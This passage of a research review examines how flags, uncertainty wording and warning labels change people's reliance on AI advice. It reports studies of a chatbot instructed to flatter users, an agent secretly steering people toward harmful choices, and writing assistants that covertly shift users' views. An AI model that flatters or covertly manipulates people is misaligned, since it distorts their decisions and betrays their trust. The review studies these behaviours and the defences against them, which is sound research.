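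Participants agreed with the AI about these later candidates 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. This drop in improvement is only two or three points, but it occurred even though all participants had made their own prediction first and knew what the AI was missing.

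A user's values are a bit like the personality rating, because they matter to the decision and the assistant can't see them unless the user mentions them. If the result carries over, showing the parent a careful argument for calling the bottle safe could make them less likely to apply their own limit. Changing the argument's format may not help much. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the format in which people saw a model's reasoning had no significant effect, and that they were more sensitive to its reliability.

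### Saying "I'm not sure"

Readers respond when a model's wording expresses doubt. In the study described by UC Irvine, people were significantly less confident in answers the model explained with low confidence than in those it explained with medium confidence, and the pattern was similar between medium and high. But it is difficult to make a model's wording match how often it is right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too much on wrong answers.

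Uncertain wording can improve reliance as well as reduce it. *I'm Not Sure, But…* reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers.

However, uncertainty about the facts is different from disagreement about values. The assistant could be quite sure that the bottle carries a 1% risk, and the parent could accept that estimate and still reject the 2% limit. If the assistant wrote "I'm not sure, but the bottle is probably safe", the parent might look for better studies, but they need to decide how much risk to accept.

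### Showing people an AI's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing value disclosure itself. The researchers had 149 people in India and the US write two short texts each, on subjects such as a favorite food, while GPT-4o suggested the next few words. Three of the four groups first saw charts of the AI's "values", such as how important it rated family, work and religion. These values came from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions.

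On average, the AI's share of the finished text was about 20% lower in the groups that saw the charts. Only one group's drop was significant, from 36.4% of the text to 23.8%. The test seems to have treated each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

Among people who saw the charts, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, which is the pattern a good flag should produce. But Gao and colleagues didn't check for this pattern in the group that saw no charts, and people may use fewer suggestions from an AI with different values simply because they don't like the suggestions. People who saw their own values charted next to the AI's should have found it easiest to correct for the difference, yet they relied on the AI no less than the others who saw charts.

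Most of the AI's suggestions also had nothing to do with the values in the charts. Learning that an AI ranks work above religion gives a person little reason to refuse its help with a sentence about cornbread. So the charts probably worked mostly like Flag A, by making people warier in general. That may be welcome in personal writing, and the group with the significant drop did write more distinctive texts. It would be less welcome if the same wariness led readers to ignore sound safety advice.

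### Several viewpoints and false balance

An assistant can also present several framings and let the reader choose. In the study by Stray and colleagues, answers that gave each side of a political issue a short paragraph won similar approval from both sides. This approach risks false balance, which gives a poorly supported claim the same standing as a well-supported one.

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that offered eight articles on climate change. Four were mainstream and four opposed climate action, including two that alleged a secret plot. Among 177 Americans, those who strongly believed in conspiracy theories rated their trust in the chatbot 5.48 out of 7, while those who hardly believed in them rated it 4.39. The researchers had expected the opposite. A smaller study of people with conspiracy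 beliefs about the climate also found that believers were more positive about the chatbot.

Dubey and colleagues consider such chatbots a promising way to reach people who avoid opposing views. But nobody in the main study used a one-sided chatbot, so it's unclear whether the balance caused the extra trust. Believers also spent less time than the others on three of the four mainstream articles. And a source that gives half its space to poorly supported claims deserves less trust as a guide to the evidence, so the lower rating may be more justified.

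Assistants can avoid false balance by flagging only the part of an answer that depends on values. For example, an assistant can state without a flag that human activity is warming the planet, then say that how much people should give up now to slow the warming depends on values. Saying "some people would want a stricter limit" also doesn't imply that toxicologists disagree about the bottle. Some readers may still think they do, so the assistant should also say how well the evidence supports its estimate.

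### Too many flags

Besides the 2% limit, the assistant made contestable choices in the bottle answer about which studies to count, what to count as harm and whether to mention the price. Flagging five choices at the length of the specific flag would add 170 words to a 15-word answer.

Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep turning out not to matter. They suggest varying a disclaimer or showing it only where errors are common. For value judgments, the equivalent is to flag a choice only where reasonable readers would decide differently.

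The earlier example of 1,000 products shows how many flags this could avoid. The parent accepts risks below 1% and the hiker accepts risks below 10%, so they disagree only about the 80 products between those limits. If most people's limits fall in that range, the assistant can leave the other 920 answers unflagged, and readers will have more reason to pay attention when a flag appears. But somebody has to decide whose limits count as reasonable, and a parent who wants a limit of 0.1% would get no flag on a product with a risk of 0.5%.

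### Flags that make the rest look better

Some of Todkar's participants took disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. These are only comments, but they resemble the result of the experiment in which patients trusted a surgeon's expertise more after he admitted a bias toward surgery.

A flag could therefore reduce reliance on one claim and still leave the reader worse off. Suppose an assistant makes five claims whose framing a reader would reject on reflection. Without flags, the reader has an 80% chance of relying on each, and so wrongly relies on an average of 4. If the assistant flags one claim, the reader's chance of relying on it falls to 30%, but the assistant seems so candid that the chance for each of the others rises to 95%. The reader now wrongly relies on an average of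 4.1 claims. Researchers who measured only reliance on the flagged claim would conclude that the flag was very effective.

Assistants could reduce this effect by saying what the flags cover, for example that they mark only choices likely to change a decision. But readers would have to notice and understand that explanation too.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested a flag on a contested framing in an AI answer. The nearest tests are on news articles. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that highlighting biased phrases helped readers spot biased words, while labels for political leaning did little or nothing. This supports specific flags, but spotting a slanted word is different from deciding whether to rely on the article. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) also tested detection, by having readers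 mark biased phrases in an article themselves.

In *It makes you think* (2025), people drawing up shortlists saw critiques of an AI's suggestions, similar in form to a specific flag, along with alternatives. These prompted them to think more critically. The study had only 24 participants and mostly qualitative results, so it can't show whether they made better use of the suggestions.

To test a flag properly, researchers would need to know which readers would endorse the framing. They could ask people how much risk they would accept from everyday products, then wait a few weeks so that the question was no longer fresh. The same people would ask an assistant about a product and decide whether to use it. Researchers can't give people a product with a 1% chance of harming them, so the harm could be the loss of a cash bonus. The first survey would ask about that risk too.

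Each person would get one of four answers at random. Three would be the versions of the bottle answer, adapted to the product. The fourth would have a flag as long as the specific one, but about a choice that didn't affect the verdict. If this flag lowered reliance as much as the specific one did, readers would be reacting to the presence of a flag and not to its content.

The main result would be the gap in reliance between people whose limit is above the estimated risk and people whose limit is below it. In the 100-reader example, the gap is zero with no flag or with Flag A, and 50 percentage points with Flag B.

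To find where a flag fails, researchers could also ask participants whether they saw it, what someone with a limit of 0.5% should do, and whether the flag applied to them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of flags on manipulative tactics, took participants back through their own chats and asked what they thought when the first flag appeared. The session should also include unflagged claims, some of them false, to test whether the flag raises trust in claims without one. To measure alarm fatigue, some participants would need to use the assistant for a month with a flag on every answer, and others with a flag on one answer in twelve.

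This would take more people than most studies so far have included. If about 70% of readers rely on an answer and 60% would endorse its framing, comparing two versions would require about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, and about 2,700 for a 10-point gap. With 149 people, as in the study by Gao and colleagues, the gap would have to be about 43 points, nearly as large as Flag B's, to have the same chance of being detected.

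## How warning labels about an AI system change trust and influence

A warning label describes the whole system, so nobody has to decide which individual claims to flag. The developer of the bottle assistant could put one line above every chat, such as "This assistant's safety advice reflects its developer's values." Such a label may well change what people think of the assistant, but it might not change how much the assistant influences them.

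### A chatbot that always takes your side

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a flattering chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o in live, eight-turn chats. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

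Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The basic label was "This chatbot is AI, not human." The flattery warning was that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A longer version added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and said how much they agreed that they should apologize, make amends or change something about themselves.

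The table shows each label's effect compared with no label. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| | Basic label | Flattery warning | Longer warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 | −0.11* | −0.11* |
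| Its objectivity | Under 0.08 | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

These effects are small. At a *d* of 0.18, if we randomly picked one person who saw no label and one who saw the warning, the person who saw no label would trust the chatbot more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

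Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed people's perceptions of the chatbot but not its influence on them, though this difference is less clear than statistical significance alone suggests. The longer warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, almost as much as it lowered the chatbot's rated objectivity. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to +0.02, so the true effect on that belief could be as large as the effect on trust. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and several of the changes in trust are also smaller than that. Their conclusion is better supported for people's intention to repair the relationship, which the longer warning is unlikely to have raised by more than 0.09.

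Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering version, so the experiment can't show what share of the flattery's influence the labels removed. It also measured people's intentions without checking whether they apologized.

One explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't change. Participants felt just as validated and cared for with a warning as without one. They may also have thought the warning applied to other people.

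The word "may" in the warning probably didn't help either. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance they were in the right should stay at 50% if the chatbot agrees with everybody, because its agreement tells them nothing. If it always agrees with people who are right but with only half of those who are wrong, its agreement should raise their estimate to 67%. The warning fits both cases, so users knew the direction of the bias but not its size, as with the disclosed conflicts of interest in the coin-jar experiment.

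### Exposing manipulation as it happens

A much more detailed warning had much larger effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI agent that was secretly steering them toward something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. About half of the participants used an interface that exposed what the agent was doing.

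After the agent's third reply, a notice interrupted the chat to warn that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag below it showing the kind of pressure it used, such as emotional or social. Users could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

People who saw these disclosures rated the agent as much less ethical (*d* = −0.85). Their trust in its good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale (*d* = −0.84). Their intention to act on its advice fell less (*d* = −0.52), so here too the disclosures changed opinions of the system more than intended reliance on it. They also reduced the agent's influence by 78%. People moved 15.3 points toward its position on a 100-point scale without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them.

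The experiment didn't measure any real choices, such as what people did with their money. The researchers had instructed the agent to back off when a participant resisted. If the disclosures led people to resist more, some of the benefit may have come from the agent backing off, whereas a real manipulator might push harder.

The tags were also unusually reliable because they came from the agent itself, which had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply. Real manipulators won't supply that information. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human annotators. Since every participant got a manipulative agent, it's unclear whether people using the interface would also reject honest advice.

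At the end of the session, the researchers told both groups what the agent had been trying to do. People who first learned this then still rated the advice more favorably than those who had seen the tags, by 0.34 to 0.51 on five ratings, including whether they planned to act on the advice. Timing may not account for the whole difference, because the late explanation was also less detailed than the tags.

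### Telling people that a model opposes their party

Many Americans already think AI models lean left, and politicians increasingly attack the models for it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such accusations affect the models' ability to persuade. Each of their 2,144 American participants held an economic misconception, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. In three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. The researchers told it not to deceive anyone.

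Before the chat, some Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, along with facts about Altman's politics.

Without a warning, participants' agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder warning reduced this persuasion by 23%, to 0.93 points, and the stronger one reduced it by 28%, to 0.86 points. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger warning. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that AI systems can be biased.

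After reading the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT rather than ignoring it. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, while the effect on their beliefs was about 0.22. Trust ratings can therefore understate a warning's effect on influence as well as overstate it, though a question about chatbots in general is an imprecise measure of trust in ChatGPT.

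But ChatGPT was correcting mistakes in these conversations, so the warnings made accurate information less persuasive. They had this effect on both parties, although the two sides had read opposite things about the model. A factually accurate warning can evidently reduce a model's influence whether or not the model is slanted on the question being discussed.

Whether such a warning helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 conversations and wrong in 20, and moves people by 1.20 points each time. The net movement toward the truth is 60 × 1.20, or 72 points. If a warning reduces each movement to 0.86 points, the total falls to about 52. The warning would help only if the model were wrong more often than right, or if its errors did much more harm than its corrections did good.

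### When the bias enters people's own writing

In early experiments on slanted models, researchers hid the slant from participants. Fisher, Reinecke and colleagues (2024), in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, didn't tell participants that the models could be biased until a thorough debriefing at the end, which was meant to limit any lasting effect. This is common in psychology, but it assumes that people can discard an influence once they know about it.

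Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested that assumption in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing, some with an AI that suggested phrases in favor of it. Those who got the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, and it was larger than the effect of reading the AI's arguments as a list.

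In a second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, weeks after the researchers recorded their views. Some were warned about the AI assistant's bias before writing, and others were told about it immediately after. Neither message significantly reduced how far their attitudes shifted. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The researchers based the messages on ones in real AI applications, according to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*.

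The difference from the ChatGPT warnings may depend on where people encounter the bias. Someone reading an argument against rent control from ChatGPT can recognize it as ChatGPT's and resist it. But someone who has just written three paragraphs in favor of standardized testing with an assistant's help may infer from their own writing that they support it, and distrusting the assistant won't undo that. The flattering chatbot repeated what people wanted to believe about themselves, so to resist it they had to argue against their own side of the story. Williams-Ceci, whose experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism, wonders whether warnings would work better alongside the biased suggestions.

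### Errors that people can check

Warnings are more likely to work when people can see for themselves whether the AI is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether each had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each picture. It was always wrong about one type of sample and right about the rest.

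In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of the samples it got wrong. Students who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misjudged 20%, and those who had read that 20% were wrong misjudged 13%. Only the last group did significantly better than the uninformed students, and only in the second half of the task. The two informed groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so it isn't clear that the wording mattered.

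The students who had read about errors did as well as the others on samples where the AI was right. A good warning should achieve this, and few of the other experiments could have detected it. But the task was so easy that people hardly needed the AI.

A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes had less consistent effects. In the second experiment, it lowered errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In the third, with the same warning and nearly the same task, the error rate was 32% for warned participants, 35% for unwarned ones and only 4% for people who worked without the AI. After the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group's error rate fell to 15% and the unwarned group's to 24%, while the group that had never used the AI had a rate of 6%. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning helped people unlearn the AI's bias, but the difference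 between the warned and unwarned groups was still not significant.

### Labels that only disclose the use of AI

Many labels tell readers only that AI wrote or edited a text, and these labels often lower trust. *LLM or Human* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann. In those experiments, people and organizations were consistently trusted less when they disclosed using AI, because the disclosure made their work seem less legitimate. In another study, readers rated identical texts far more highly when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI".

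Such labels seem to do very little in chats. Neither the basic banner on the flattering chatbot nor the AI label on the campaign chatbot made a detectable difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Newspaper readers expect a journalist to have written the article, so the loss of trust in news labeled as AI-written may come largely from surprise, as it seemed to when *Nature* endorsed a candidate.

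Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed labels reduce trust further in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*. They recruited 40 people to read short news articles and excluded six who missed or skipped a label they had been told to read. Everyone read four articles without a label, then eight more with either a one-line label or a paragraph on what the AI had done, how editors had checked it and where to report errors.

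| | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Chose to see the article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed label significantly lowered trust only for lifestyle articles, and the overall drop in subscriptions narrowly missed significance. Nearly two-thirds of the participants nevertheless preferred the detailed label. These results are only suggestive, because the study had so few participants and always showed the unlabeled articles first. The detailed label also disclosed more use of AI, so readers may have objected to that rather than to the extra detail. For lightly edited articles, the one-line label mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph-long label mentioned structuring the text and suggesting facts to check.

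None of this is good evidence about value disclosure. A reader who learns that AI drafted an article hasn't learned about any value judgment they might share or reject. A human toxicologist and an AI assistant could both call the bottle safe below a 2% chance of harm, and the label "written by AI" wouldn't reveal that limit. Disclosed values can also raise or lower ratings depending on what they are, as they did for Dr. Spence. That AI labels reduced trust in newspapers isn't a good reason for a developer to expect to lose trust by publishing its threshold.

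### Why some warnings reduce influence

The table compares the warnings by what people learned from them, when they saw them and what they could do in response.

| Warning | What people learned | When | Possible response | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbot | It may agree when they are wrong | Throughout | Doubt its agreement | No detectable fall |
| Manipulative agent | Which phrase, tactic and aim | Reply by reply | Reject that phrase or aim | Fell by 78% |
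| ChatGPT's politics | Which way it leans | Before | Argue back | Fell by 23–28% |
| Writing assistant | It is biased | Before or after | Distrust the assistant | No detectable fall |
| Diagnostic AI, general warning | It can make mistakes | Before | Look at the cells | Fell in one of two experiments |

The specificity of the warnings fits the results better than their timing does. The largest effect came from disclosures about particular phrases, and a warning that gave the direction of ChatGPT's bias worked better than one that didn't. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the flattery warning stayed on the screen throughout and had little effect, while the warning about ChatGPT's politics came before the chat and partly worked. But the experiments differ in many other ways, including the topic and how the researchers measured influence, so this comparison is only a rough guide.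 The manipulation study also tested its notice, tags and explanations together, so it's unclear which of them caused the effect.

A warning's effect probably depends as much on what people can do with it as on its wording. Someone who doubts a diagnosis can look at the cells again, but someone who doubts a chatbot's flattering view of a quarrel has only their own memory to check it against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot instead, for example by having it ask questions or bring in other perspectives. A question such as "How would your friend describe what happened?" would give the user something to weigh against the chatbot's agreement.

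The label "This assistant's safety advice reflects its developer's values" is neither specific nor useful. A label for the whole system can be specific, such as "This assistant calls a product safe if it estimates the chance of harm below 2%. If you want a stricter limit, ask for the estimate." Six of the 40 newspaper readers missed or skipped a label they had been told to read, so the developer should probably show this one only when somebody asks whether a product is safe.
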